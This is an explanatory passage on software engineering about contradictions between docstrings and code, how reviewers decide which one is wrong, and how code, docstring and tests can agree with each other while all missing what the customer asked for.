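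Developers fixed five of the contradictions that @tComment found, four by changing the comment and one by changing the code. A tool that always rewrites the comment would have been right in four of these cases, but in the fifth it would have documented a bug as intended behavior. It would have been wrong in every case in METAMON's test set, because all the faults there were in the code.

When a docstring and the code disagree, a reviewer needs other evidence, such as the original request, the project's history or the code that calls the function, to decide which is wrong. If the calling code uses the length of `remove_duplicates(customers)` to count different customers, the docstring describes what the program needs and the code is wrong.

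Code, docstring and tests that agree with each other can also mislead a programmer. Suppose a customer asks for a function like `replaceChars`, but the programmer thinks the customer wants an ordinary search and replace. She writes code that does this, a docstring that describes it, and a test that expects `hiplo` when the customer wanted `hippo`. The test passes and the docstring is accurate, but the function is not what the customer asked for. An AI model that misreads a request and then writes all three can make the same mistake. A second person would be more likely to notice it if they wrote a test from the customer's request before looking at the code or docstring.
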